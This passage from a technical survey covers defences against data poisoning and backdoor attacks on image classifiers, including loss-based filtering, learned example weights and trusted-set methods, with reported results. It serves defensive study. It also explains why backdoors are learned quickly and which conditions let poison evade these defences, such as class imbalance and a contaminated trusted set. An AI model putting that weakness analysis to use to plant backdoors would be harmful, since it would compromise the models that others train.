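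3. For each selected image, estimate how a small change in each pixel would affect the validation loss. Change the pixels in the direction that lowers it, by at most about 6% of the full brightness range.
4. Continue training on the altered images together with the rest, and update the alterations a few times.

The third step differentiates the influence formula once more, with respect to the pixels. To save time, the method calculates the curvature only for the top layers of the network. Basu and colleagues found that influence scores can be inaccurate in deep networks, but the selection depends only on how the scores rank.

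Van and colleagues first tested HINT against a mixture of four attacks meant to lower general accuracy. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. EPIC is a defence that drops training examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest of their class.

| Share of training images poisoned | No defence | HINT | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| 40% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 87.4% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
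| 100% | 48.6% | 90.8% | 84.7% |

When every training image is poisoned, reweighting has no clean images to favour, but changing the pixels can still weaken the poison, as the last row shows. HINT was less successful in this case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where accuracy was 88.9% with HINT and 74.6% without a defence.

They also tested four targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, with five trials each. The first two poisoned 1% of the data for a network trained from scratch. The other two poisoned 10% of a small dataset used to retrain the top layers of an existing network.

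| Attack | No defence | HINT | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (Witches' Brew) | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| MetaPoison | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Feature collision (Poison Frogs) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Against gradient matching, accuracy was 93.0% with HINT and 90.4% with EPIC, compared with 93.7% without a defence. Training took about 40 minutes with HINT and 27 without it. Altering more images did not help. At a poison rate of 60%, accuracy was 92.1% when HINT altered a quarter of the images and 91.7% when it altered all of them.

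Five trials per attack are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Van and colleagues did not test backdoors, which HINT could miss because it measures influence on clean images. The method also relies on changing an input slightly in any direction, which is possible with pixels but not with the words in a text.

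## Is a poisoned example hard or easy to learn?

A poisoned example can be hard or easy to learn, depending on the kind of poison. A network usually takes a long time to fit an isolated wrong label, so the loss on that example stays high. It often learns a backdoor early, so the loss on the poisoned examples drops quickly. Deleting high-loss examples may therefore remove the label errors and keep the backdoor, while deleting low-loss examples may do the reverse.

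The training loss is attractive as a suspicion score because training already computes it, so it requires no Hessian or extra gradients. It also drives the weight updates in some probabilistic methods, such as the Bayesian Data Scheduler, a defence against harmful fine-tuning.

### Why the speed differs

Suppose the training data consists of separate patterns, and a model has one parameter for each. If a pattern occurs in a share s of the examples, then with a squared loss the model's error on it shrinks as e^(−st), where t is training time. The loss shrinks as the square of the error, e^(−2st).

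| Pattern | Share of the data | Loss left at t = 50 | Loss left at t = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with the attacker's label | 5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Common clean pattern | 1% | 37% | 0% |
| Rare clean pattern | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| One wrong label among 50,000 | 0.002% | 99.8% | 98% |

The trigger is easy to learn because every poisoned example follows the same rule. A random label error has no other examples to reinforce it, so the model has to memorise it. In this model, how easily a pattern is learned depends on how many examples share it, not on whether an attacker put it there. A trigger in only 0.1% of the data would have the same loss as the rare clean pattern.

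At t = 50 a low loss is a sign of the backdoor, but by t = 500 the common clean examples have equally low losses. The distinction is less clear in real networks, because they also learn some patterns faster than others for reasons unrelated to frequency.

### Keeping the low-loss examples

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong. Early in training, it was more accurate on the correctly labelled images than on the others, whether the errors were random or systematic. This suggests minimising a trimmed loss, which counts only the best-fitting share α of the n examples:

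minimise Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over i in S, choosing both θ and a set S of αn examples

Finding the best combination is intractable in general, so the algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the αn examples with the lowest current loss.
2. Retrain on those examples, then return to step 1.

Each example has a weight of 1 or 0, and the weights can change in every round. In the toy dataset of nine clean 10s and one poisoned 110, the first guess is 20. The 110 is 90 away from that guess and each 10 is 10 away, so with α = 0.9 the algorithm drops the 110 and the next guess is 10.

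For linear regression with corrupted outputs, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to noise. The proof requires a large enough share of clean data, and α must be smaller than that share, so the defender needs to know roughly how much of the data is clean.

Another of their theorems covers data from several groups, each with its own rule. The algorithm converges to one group's rule if it starts close enough to that rule and the group is large enough. Suppose there are nine 10s and nine 110s, and the defender keeps half of the values. Starting from a guess of 59, the algorithm settles on 10, but from 61 it settles on 110, so the defender can't tell from the losses alone which group is clean.

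When a backdoor is rare, a large network can fit both the clean and the poisoned images, so learning one group does not prevent it from learning the other. If the poisoned images reach a low loss first, trimming the highest-loss images removes only clean ones. Keeping the lowest-loss half of a dataset can then double the poison rate.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) measured almost exactly this doubling in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They tested DBD, an earlier defence that learns image features without labels, trains a final layer with labels, and then trusts the labels of the half of the examples with the lowest loss. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, the poison rate in the trusted half was nearly twice the original rate for all six attacks. For five of them it rose from 10% to over 19%, and all six still succeeded every time.

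In Shen and Sanghavi's own backdoor experiment, by contrast, the network learned the clean images before the 250 poisoned ones they had planted in CIFAR-10, so keeping low-loss examples was the right choice.

### Training against the fastest-learned examples

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found the opposite order in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks, and the loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. They point out that the earlier evidence that clean examples are learned first covered only simple BadNets attacks. The poison rate probably matters too, since 250 images are only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, and the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates.

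"Anti-Backdoor Learning" still advises against simply deleting the low-loss examples. The loss curves are averages, so some poisoned images have a high loss and would remain, and several attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. The paper's method, ABL, uses two stages instead.

In the first stage, which lasts 20 passes in later tests, the training program multiplies each example's loss by the sign of (ℓᵢ − γ), with γ = 0.5. When a loss falls below 0.5, the sign turns negative and training pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean images tend to stay around 0.5, where the network gives the image's label a probability of about 61%. The network learns poisoned images so quickly that their losses drop well below 0.5 despite this push. The defender then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

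The second stage minimises

(average loss on the other 99%) − (average loss on the isolated 1%)

Both terms are averages, so each isolated example in effect has a weight of −99 if every other example has a weight of 1. If 10 of every 100 examples are poisoned and one of those 10 is isolated, the nine that the defender missed contribute +9 and the isolated one contributes −99. ABL can therefore counter 5,000 poisoned images after finding only 500. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the data was enough even when half of it was poisoned.

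With a small positive weight, a large network may still learn a backdoor, only later. A negative weight instead pushes the network away from the backdoor, but the loss on the isolated examples can then rise without limit, so training has no minimum to reach. Later tests run this unlearning for only five passes, with very small steps.

The original ABL paper reports almost the same accuracy as training on clean data, and attack success close to random guessing. Later results were worse. In 2025, Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL with a ResNet-18 classifier and 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. ABL cut average attack success from 100% to 11.2%, but WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, still succeeded 55.8% of the time. Average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 88.5%, even though they chose the best γ for each attack.

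### Telling hard clean images from poison

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents ASD, a method that treats both being easy to learn and being hard to learn as signs of poison. ASD starts from ten trusted images per class and divides the training set into a clean pool and a suspect pool. The network learns from the labels in the clean pool but uses the images in the suspect pool without their labels. As long as the poisoned images stay in the suspect pool, the network never trains on the attacker's labels, so its loss on them stays high and a low loss is a sign of clean data.

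For the first 60 passes, the method enlarges the clean pool by ten low-loss images per class every five passes. For the next 30, the pool includes the lowest-loss half of the whole dataset. By then most clean images have a low loss, but some are hard to learn and have losses as high as those of the poisoned images.

To separate poisoned images from hard clean ones, Gao and colleagues make a temporary copy of the network and train it for one pass on the whole dataset, including the suspect labels. The loss on the poisoned images falls almost to zero, while the loss on the hard clean images falls much less. They add the images with the smallest drops to the clean pool, discard the copy and repeat the process throughout the last 30 passes. The same poisoned image has a high loss in the main network and a low loss in the copy because only the copy has trained on its label.

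### Learning the backdoor on purpose

HARVEY, the 2025 defence by Zhao and Wressnegger, trains a network to be as thoroughly backdoored as possible and then uses it to find the poison. It needs no trusted images. The network's loss is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the training label. Unlike the usual loss, this one has a fixed maximum, so the defender can split the data at the halfway point, where p is 50%.

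1. Train a network on all the data for 20 passes, and select the half with the lowest loss. This half has a higher poison rate.
2. Train a new network on the selected examples, then train it briefly against the examples that look clean. Split the whole dataset again with this network, and select the lowest-loss half of the suspects.
3. Repeat step 2 for 20 rounds. The network becomes better at the backdoor and worse at everything else.
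4. Return some suspects to the clean set. The final network gives a low loss to many clean images from the attacker's chosen class, but the network from the first round can still recognise them.
5. Train the final model from scratch on the clean set.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attack success averaged 0.85% over six attacks, and accuracy averaged 93.6%, almost the same as without a defence. Against BadNets, the method found all 5,000 poisoned images but also discarded about 4,000 clean ones, which lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

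### Keeping the uncertain examples

A year later the same team took a different approach. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) keep the examples that the network remains unsure about, which is almost the reverse of trimming the highest losses. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x)

The sum runs over the classes c. With two classes, a 99% to 1% prediction has an entropy of 0.06, and a 60% to 40% prediction has an entropy of 0.67.

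Entropy at any one moment is an unreliable guide, especially late in training, when the network's predictions are confident for nearly every image. After ten warm-up passes, the method, ABCS, therefore rescales the entropies in each pass to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up for each image over 40 passes. In every pass it also trains on softened labels for the uncertain images, which keeps their entropy high and widens the gap between them and the poisoned images. The defender then trains a new model on the images with the highest totals, about 55% of CIFAR-10.

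The next table shows the 2026 results for CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 5% poison rate. The figures are averages over eight attacks and five runs, except for the last column, which shows accuracy when the training data contained no poison. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 95% to 100% of the time.

| Defence | Accuracy | Attack success | Worst attack | Accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
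| None | 94.4% | 95–100% | – | 94.6% |
| ABL | 88.6% | 25.6% | 62.4% | 83.4% |
| ASD | 93.2% | 8.8% | 34.8% | – |
| HARVEY | 93.7% | 15.3% | 75.4% | 93.8% |
| ABCS | 94.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 94.8% |

These tests come from the ABCS paper, and an independent test might be less favorable. The paper does report the failures of HARVEY, an earlier method from the same developers. HARVEY's worst result came against Adaptive Blend, an attack designed to evade detection. Against a frequency trigger, the attack success rate under HARVEY averaged 40% with a standard deviation of 51 points, so HARVEY apparently worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others. Adaptive Blend was also the hardest attack for ABCS, which let about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images into the selected set.

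All of these methods depend on the network learning the poison quickly, though ASD depends on this only in its last stage. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the early gap between the losses of clean and poisoned images was smaller at a poison rate of 1%, though ABCS still kept attack success below 5%. When half of the poisoned images carried random labels, the network learned the backdoor more slowly. Attack success for BadNets without a defense fell to 73%, but success against ABCS rose from 1.0% to 16.6%.

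### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

Label errors alone can create a backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack called FLIP that changes labels but no images. Changing 3% of CIFAR-10's labels led the trained network to misclassify 99.7% of triggered test images from the targeted class, although the trigger appeared nowhere in the training set. Accuracy on clean images fell by about three percentage points.

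One test for changed labels checked whether each image's nearest neighbours shared its label. How well it worked depended on the network used to measure similarity. When the attacker wanted dogs classified as cats, a network trained on the poisoned labels gave an AUC of 0.546, barely better than chance. The same type of network trained on clean labels gave 0.995, and DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels, gave 0.967. The training loss also comes from a network that has fitted the suspect labels, so it may be just as misleading here.

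Dey and Islam also retrained the classifier after each defence. Their preferred check compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of each class. Confident Learning had a higher AUC than this check on two of the four pairs of classes they tried. Yet on the dog-to-cat attack, attack success was 2.6 times as high after Confident Learning as after their check. Beyond a certain point, finding more of the changed labels did not reduce attack success further.

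### The cost to rare and unusual data

Deleting high-loss examples disproportionately harms rare classes. In the digit experiment by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, the network learned the rare digits much later than the common ones. A defender who ranked the examples by loss between those two points would probably have discarded many of the rare digits. This damage can be difficult to see in overall accuracy, because misclassifying all of a class that makes up 1% of the test set lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point.

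Deleting low-loss examples removes a different part of the clean data, such as easy images, near-duplicates and typical members of the attacker's chosen class. HARVEY discarded more clean data when the training set contained many copies of one clean image.

ABL does the most harm when the dataset is clean, because the 1% of images it isolates are then all clean and it trains the model against them. In the 2026 tests, this lowered accuracy on unpoisoned Tiny-ImageNet from 62.2% to 37.5%.

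ABCS keeps hard images, which should help rare classes, but it can discard too much. A version that kept 49% of Tiny-ImageNet instead of 82% reached 38.5% accuracy instead of 61.1%. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes of unequal size, the standard version averaged 97.8% accuracy, compared with 97.9% without a defence. Its average attack success rate there was about 1.4%, compared with 57.6% for ABL. On the two hardest classes, Zhao and Wressnegger report accuracy similar to or better than that of a model trained on all the clean data.

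Stronger imbalance can defeat the low-loss rule completely. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, shrank nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes, then added poisoned images from the small classes, labeled as the large one. When the large class was twice the size of each small one, ABL detected 23.6% of the BadNets poison. When it was 100 times the size, ABL detected no poison from BadNets or from eight of the other nine attacks. At that ratio the large class makes up about 92% of the data. The network can learn it almost at once, so the lowest-loss 1% probably consists of ordinary images from that class.

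Other defences also got worse. Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers in a network's internal features, detected 29.7% of the BadNets poison, down from 55.6%. Attacks became easier on handwritten digits, where the same number of poisoned images produced a higher attack success rate as the imbalance grew.

The team's own method, Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), does not use the training loss. It relies on the observation that a trigger usually still works when the image is slightly noisy, while predictions for clean images change more. A network first trains on the suspect data until it has learned any backdoor. The score of an image x is then

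ΔP(x) = average over noise ε of max |p(c|x) − p(c|x + ε)|

where the maximum is over the classes c. In the experiments, each average used three noisy copies of the image. A low score is suspicious. The defender sets the threshold with a trusted set of 100 clean images, so that about 5% of them fall below it.

Because RPP scores each image separately, class sizes affect it less. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it detected 96.7% of the poison at a ratio of 2 and 100% at a ratio of 100, with false-alarm rates of 3.2% and 9.2%. Across all ten attacks at the higher ratio, detection ranged from 52% to 100%. False-alarm rates reached 25%, although the theory puts the limit at about 6% for clean images that resemble the trusted ones. This may be because the network has already trained on the images under inspection, which makes its predictions for them more stable than for the trusted images.

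The experiments measure detection but don't test whether the attack still succeeds after retraining. At a poison rate of 1%, a false-alarm rate of 9.2% would flag about nine clean images for every poisoned one. Lin and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative trusted set could also spread the false alarms unevenly, especially among underrepresented groups.

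## Can the weights be learned from a small trusted set?

A defender with a small trusted set can learn the weights during training by giving more weight to examples that reduce the loss on that set. This works well against wrong labels, sometimes with as few as 100 trusted images. There is much less evidence that it stops backdoors. The weights also become unreliable once the model fits the trusted set.

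Learning the weights from a trusted set spares the defender from deciding in advance whether a high or a low loss is suspicious. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out that the usual rules contradict each other. Methods for wrong labels favour examples with a low loss, while methods for rare classes favour those with a high loss, so neither rule works on a dataset with both problems. They argue that the problem is ill-defined without some unbiased data to show what the model should do well on.

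### Two nested problems

Learning the weights is a bilevel optimisation problem. The inner problem is ordinary weighted training, which finds the best parameters for a given set of weights:

θ*(w) = the θ that minimises Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The outer problem chooses the weights by how well the resulting model does on the m trusted examples, whose losses are written ℓⱼᵛ:

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises (1/m) Σ ℓⱼᵛ(θ*(w))

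In the toy dataset of nine clean 10s and one poisoned 110, suppose the trusted set is a single 10. Lowering the 110's weight from 1 to 0.1 reduces the trusted loss from 50 to 0.6, and a weight of 0 reduces it to 0. Solving the outer problem therefore gives the poisoned value a weight of 0 without a suspicion score.

Testing one set of weights this way takes a full training run for a neural network, and a dataset of 50,000 images has 50,000 weights to choose. Practical methods therefore approximate the inner problem. SEAL, a defence for language models, also uses a bilevel set-up to choose fine-tuning data.

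### Looking one step ahead

Ren and colleagues choose new weights for every batch by looking only one training step ahead:

1. Draw a batch of training examples and a batch of trusted examples.
2. Write down a trial update in which each training example has an adjustable weight εᵢ: θ̂(ε) = θ − η Σ εᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ).
3. Compute the average trusted loss at θ̂(ε), and differentiate it with respect to each εᵢ at ε = 0.
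4. Reverse the signs, so that a positive number means the example would lower the trusted loss, and replace negative numbers with 0.
5. Divide by the total, so that the weights in the batch add up to 1. If they are all 0, leave them at 0.
6. Discard the trial update and take the real training step with these weights.

The chain rule gives the derivative in the third step:

∂ℓᵛ/∂εᵢ = −η ∇ℓᵛ(θ) · ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

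Here ℓᵛ is the average loss on the trusted set. Before normalisation, each weight is therefore proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the trusted set's gradient, or is 0 if that product is negative. TracIn uses the same product to measure an example's effect on a query, so the learned weight is an impact score for a single step, with the trusted set as the query. The training program computes it before the step instead of afterwards.

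Suppose the trusted gradient is (1, 0) and the batch contains three examples:

| Example | Gradient | Product with the trusted gradient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.1) | −0.6 | 0 |

The positive products already add up to 1, so normalising changes nothing. The weighted gradient is (0.68, 0.34), while the ordinary average is about (0.13, 0.40). A training step with these weights lowers the trusted loss about five times as much as an ordinary step of the same size.

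Most of B's gradient lies in the second direction, which has no effect on the trusted loss at this point. B would get the same weight of 0.2 whether it is a useful example of something missing from the trusted set or trains the model to respond to a trigger.

Like other scores based on gradient products, this weighting favours examples with long gradients. Gradient length counts twice here, because the training step multiplies the larger weight by the longer gradient. Before normalisation, an example with a gradient twice as long contributes four times as much to the step. Examples that the model already fits well get almost no weight, even if they are clean.

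Ren and colleagues estimate that the method takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They prove that the loss on the trusted set never rises if the steps are small enough and every trusted batch contains the whole set. The method still updates the model with a combination of gradients from the training data, whereas training directly on the trusted set would quickly overfit such a small sample.

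### The label-noise experiments of 2018

Ren and colleagues first changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at random, and gave their method 1,000 clean images. The table shows test accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the noisy data | 68.0% | 50.7% |
| Training on the 1,000 clean images only | 46.6% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 78.7% | 54.5% |
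| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning on the clean images | 86.6% | 58.5% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 61.3% |

Ren and colleagues drew each example's random weight from a bell curve and replaced negative numbers with 0, which removes about half of each batch. These random weights gained 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 for the learned weights. Ren and colleagues suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, making it harder for the network to memorise individual errors. The CIFAR-10 result therefore gives little evidence about the value of the trusted set. The advantage of learned weights is clearer on CIFAR-100.

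A second experiment was closer to an attack because all the wrong labels were for the same class. The noise level was again 40%, and the trusted set had only ten images per class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 59.5% with ordinary training, 69.5% with random weights and 86.7% with learned weights. Stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the same 100 clean images gave 85.2%, so a much simpler use of the trusted set gave most of the gain. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 59.3% with learned weights and 55.8% with the best alternative.

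Ren and colleagues also checked the weights on images the network had never seen, and most of the mislabelled ones got a weight of 0. Reducing the trusted set to 15 images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about two percentage points, and enlarging it beyond 100 did not help. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean images to match the accuracy of reweighting. When the training data had no wrong labels, training with learned weights did slightly worse than ordinary training.

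None of these experiments included a trigger or a targeted attack.

### Learning a function from loss to weight

*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) replaces the separate weights with a function V(ℓ; Θ), which takes an example's current loss ℓ and returns its weight. The function is a neural network with one hidden layer and parameters Θ. With 100 hidden units, it has 301 parameters, however large the dataset is.

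Each round has three updates. The training program makes a trial update of the main model using the current weights, adjusts Θ to lower the trusted loss of the trial model, and then updates the main model with the new weights. The chain rule gives the direction in which Θ moves:

ΔΘ ∝ Σ [∇ℓᵛ · ∇ℓᵢ] · ∂V(ℓᵢ; Θ)/∂Θ

The bracket is similar to the gradient product of Ren and colleagues, except that the trusted gradient comes from the trial model. The update raises the curve near a loss of 0.2 if examples there mostly have positive products, and lowers it near a loss of 3 if examples there mostly have negative ones. The curve carries over updates from earlier batches, unlike weights calculated afresh for every batch.

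*CMW-Net* (2022), a later method that adapts the curve to different classes, describes many hand-designed weighting schemes as special cases of Meta-Weight-Net. For example, the learned curve can give more weight to low-loss examples when labels are wrong, or to high-loss examples when some classes are rare. The trusted set must have correct labels and equal numbers of examples from each class.

However, Meta-Weight-Net uses a single curve, so it gives the same weight to any two examples with the same loss. A correctly labelled image from a rare class and a mislabelled image from a common one may both have a loss of 3. Early in training, a backdoored image and an easy clean image may both have a loss near 0. Ren and colleagues' method can still give the two images in such a pair different weights, because the images' gradients may point in different directions.

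### When the weights stop separating clean from noisy data

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out how learned weights change over a whole training run. They analysed a version in which each example keeps its own weight between steps, within limits of 0 and 1. For a two-class network with a squared loss, the change in an example's weight is proportional to

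uᵢ · Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼᵛ) uⱼᵛ

The sum runs over the trusted examples. The errors uᵢ and uⱼᵛ are the differences between the model's outputs and the labels, and K measures the similarity between two inputs as the product of the gradients of the model's outputs.

At the start of training, all outputs are 0. Suppose a training image and a trusted image come from the same class, have a similarity of 1, and are both correctly labeled +1. The error on each is −1, so the product of the errors is +1 and the training image's weight rises. If the training image is wrongly labeled −1, its error is +1, so the product is −1 and its weight falls.

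They prove that training passes through three phases:

1. **Alignment:** The weights of correctly labelled examples rise to 1, and those of mislabelled examples fall to 0.
2. **Filtering:** The mislabelled examples stay at 0 while the model learns to fit the trusted set.
3. **Post-filtering:** The errors on the trusted set are now so small that approximation errors can outweigh the signal, and mislabelled examples may regain weight.

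Byrd and Lipton found that a large network eventually fits every example with a positive weight. The first two phases avoid this problem because the weights of mislabelled examples reach exactly 0, but the problem returns in the third phase. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled images slowly rose from 0 late in training, which can lead the network to memorise the wrong labels.

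The two-parameter toy backdoor shows how this could help an attacker. In that model, a multiplies an image's ordinary content, b multiplies the trigger, and the poisoned images are labeled −1 instead of 1. Both parameters start at 0. Because the trusted images pull a up and the poisoned ones pull it down, Ren and colleagues' rule gives the poisoned images a weight of 0. The clean training images then bring a to 1 while b stays at 0, so no backdoor forms.

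Now suppose random variation in training pushes a slightly too high, to 1.01. The trusted images now pull a down. The poisoned images do too, so they get a positive weight. The model's error is 2.01 on a poisoned image and 0.01 on a clean one. In a batch of nine clean images and one poisoned image, normalisation therefore gives the poisoned image 96% of the weight. The next step lowers both a and b. Clean images can later restore a but not b, because they contain no trigger.

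A clean-label backdoor would not depend on such an accident. Its label matches the image's content, so its gradient agrees with the trusted gradient from the start. This is one example of how clean queries can miss a backdoor.

The proof covers extremely wide networks and, in its basic form, assumes that images resemble others of their own class and not those of the other class. It concerns wrong labels, not deliberate poison. It implies that the defender should stop updating the weights, or stop training, once the trusted loss is close to zero. A larger trusted set may also help, because the model takes longer to fit it.

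Zhang, Holtz and colleagues propose a different solution, Feature-Based Reweighting (FBR), which leaves the errors out of the formula so that the signal doesn't fade as the model fits the trusted set. It compares each training image's internal features with those of the trusted images, and raises the image's weight if the trusted images it most resembles have the same label. (The published update has the opposite sign, which would lower the weights of clean images.) FBR also saves computation because it doesn't differentiate through a trial update.

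With 2,000 trusted images and 20% of CIFAR-10's labels changed at random, accuracy was 92.3% with FBR, 91.0% with FINE (the best earlier method tested) and 87.0% with ordinary training. With half the labels changed, FBR and FINE were nearly equal at 87.0% and 87.3%. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels changed to those of related classes, where FBR reached 73.2% and FINE 61.7%. The team reports that Meta-Weight-Net markedly overfits wrong labels.

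### What if the trusted set is not clean?

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Weight-Net on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed at random and a trusted set of 100 images. Accuracy was 69.99% without a defence, 91.18% with the defence when all the trusted images were correctly labelled, and 81.84% when 20 of them were mislabelled. Mislabelling those 20 images removed a little under half of the accuracy gain.

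Some other defences that rely on trusted data failed with much less contamination. In the backdoor-removal tests below, the attack succeeded 97.4% of the time without a defence.

| Defence | Bad images in the trusted set | Result with a clean set | Result with the contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector (finds poisoned images) | 1 of 100 | 99.95% of poison found | 3.11% of poison found |
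| MNTD (finds backdoored networks) | 10 of 1,000 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse (removes backdoors) | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| I-BAU (removes backdoors) | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |

Meta-Weight-Net may have done better because it averages the gradients of the trusted images. The gradients of randomly mislabelled images point in different directions and partly cancel out, while those of the correctly labelled majority point in a consistent direction. The gradients of an attacker's examples need not cancel out. In the batch of three examples, suppose that 80% of the trusted set still has the gradient (1, 0), but the other 20% is poison with the gradient (−5, 0.5). The average is then (−0.2, 0.1), and the weights of A, B and C become 0, 0.28 and 0.72. The poisoned minority reverses the ranking because its gradients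 are longer, as they would be if the model had not yet fitted the poison. Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Weight-Net using mislabelled images, so their test does not show how well it would work with a trusted set that contains a backdoor.

Checking images by hand is also an unreliable way to obtain a clean set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies to inspect CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned by one of 16 attacks. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed only labels, about 11% when it changed both labels and images, and more than 86% when it changed only images. They also wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images.

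Inspection would therefore reduce the poison rate only slightly, from 10% to about 9.5%, for attacks that change only the images. For attacks that change both images and labels, it would leave a poison rate of about 1.3%, which is more than the 0.8% that was enough to defeat I-BAU.

### Meta-Sift: finding a clean set inside the poisoned one

Meta-Sift, which Zeng and colleagues developed in response to these results, needs no trusted set. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. The method therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that training on one part gives the highest possible loss on the other:

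choose B to maximise Σ ℓᵢ(θ*(B)) over the examples outside B

Here θ*(B) is the model trained on B. B must contain at least half of the dataset and have the same number of examples from each class.

Suppose the method leaves out one value from the toy dataset. If it leaves out the 110, the model trained on the nine 10s predicts 10, and its loss on the 110 is 5,000. If it leaves out a 10, the loss on that 10 is only 61.7. The method chooses the split with the higher loss, so it leaves out the 110.

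The minimum size for B matters because a model trained only on poison would also do badly on clean data. With nine 10s and nine 110s, training on either group gives the same loss on the other, so the method cannot identify the clean group. Meta-Sift therefore assumes that most of the examples in each class are clean.

Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a continuous weight vᵢ between 0 and 1. The model trains on the losses multiplied by vᵢ, and the outer problem maximises the sum of the losses multiplied by (1 − vᵢ). As in Meta-Weight-Net, a small network calculates each weight from the example's loss, but Meta-Sift's outer problem uses the loss on low-weight examples instead of the loss on trusted data.

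The main model first trains for one pass through the data with every weight equal to 1. In the second pass, the method repeats four steps for each batch:

1. **Trial update:** Update a copy of the main model using the current weights.
2. **Gradient sampling:** Select some of the model's last few layers for the next calculation, which would be slow if it used the whole network.
3. **Weight update:** Adjust the weighting network to raise the outer objective. (The paper's formula subtracts the gradient, which would lower it.)
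4. **Real update:** Train the main model on the batch with the new weights.

Stopping after one such pass keeps most weights high, which loosely enforces the rule that most of the data belongs in B. Zeng and colleagues call the resulting pair of networks a sifter. They train several sifters with different random seeds, and their reported running times imply five. Each sifter scores a version of the dataset whose images have been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. The method averages the scores for each image and keeps the highest-scoring images in each class. To be kept, an image must therefore score well with several sifters and under several distortions.

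### How clean are the selected images?

On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images under each of 12 attacks, including random label changes, clean-label poisons and several backdoors. They ran it three times per attack, and it never selected a poisoned image. The method took about 500 seconds, compared with about seven hours for self-influence. It also selected only clean images from three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. When they altered the poisoned images to get high weights, all 1,000 selected images were still clean.

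Precision depends on how many images the defender selects. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, Meta-Sift could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10% of the data, under targeted label flipping. Under the Narcissus clean-label backdoor, precision remained high only up to about 2,000 images. Zeng and colleagues say these sets are too small to train a good model on their own. They are meant to serve as the trusted set for another defence. For a BadNets backdoor on GTSRB, I-BAU reduced attack success to 10.7% with images from Meta-Sift and to 12.6% with a truly clean set. With randomly selected images, attack success remained at 96.6%. Meta-Weight-Net also worked about as well with Meta-Sift's selection as with a clean set.

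Meta-Sift did worse when *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it on image classifiers built from a pretrained network. Defenders in this setting normally train only a small three-layer classification head, because training the whole network would take too much computing power. The tests used five datasets, with between 10% and 30% of the attacker's chosen class poisoned, and each method had to select the cleanest 1% of the images in every class. Meta-Sift let poisoned images through even for the standard backdoor attacks BadNets, Blended and SIG. It did especially badly when the attacker had poisoned both the pretrained network and the new dataset, and when the dataset was noisy, as with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

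The change of setting is a likely reason for the difference. In the original tests, Meta-Sift trained a whole network, which could learn features that separated clean images from poisoned ones. When only the head is trainable, the features are largely fixed. In other experiments with such classifiers, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that poisoned and clean images had features that were hard to tell apart, and that the model learned BadNets images at about the same speed as clean ones. A method that calculates weights from the loss then has much less information for separating the two.

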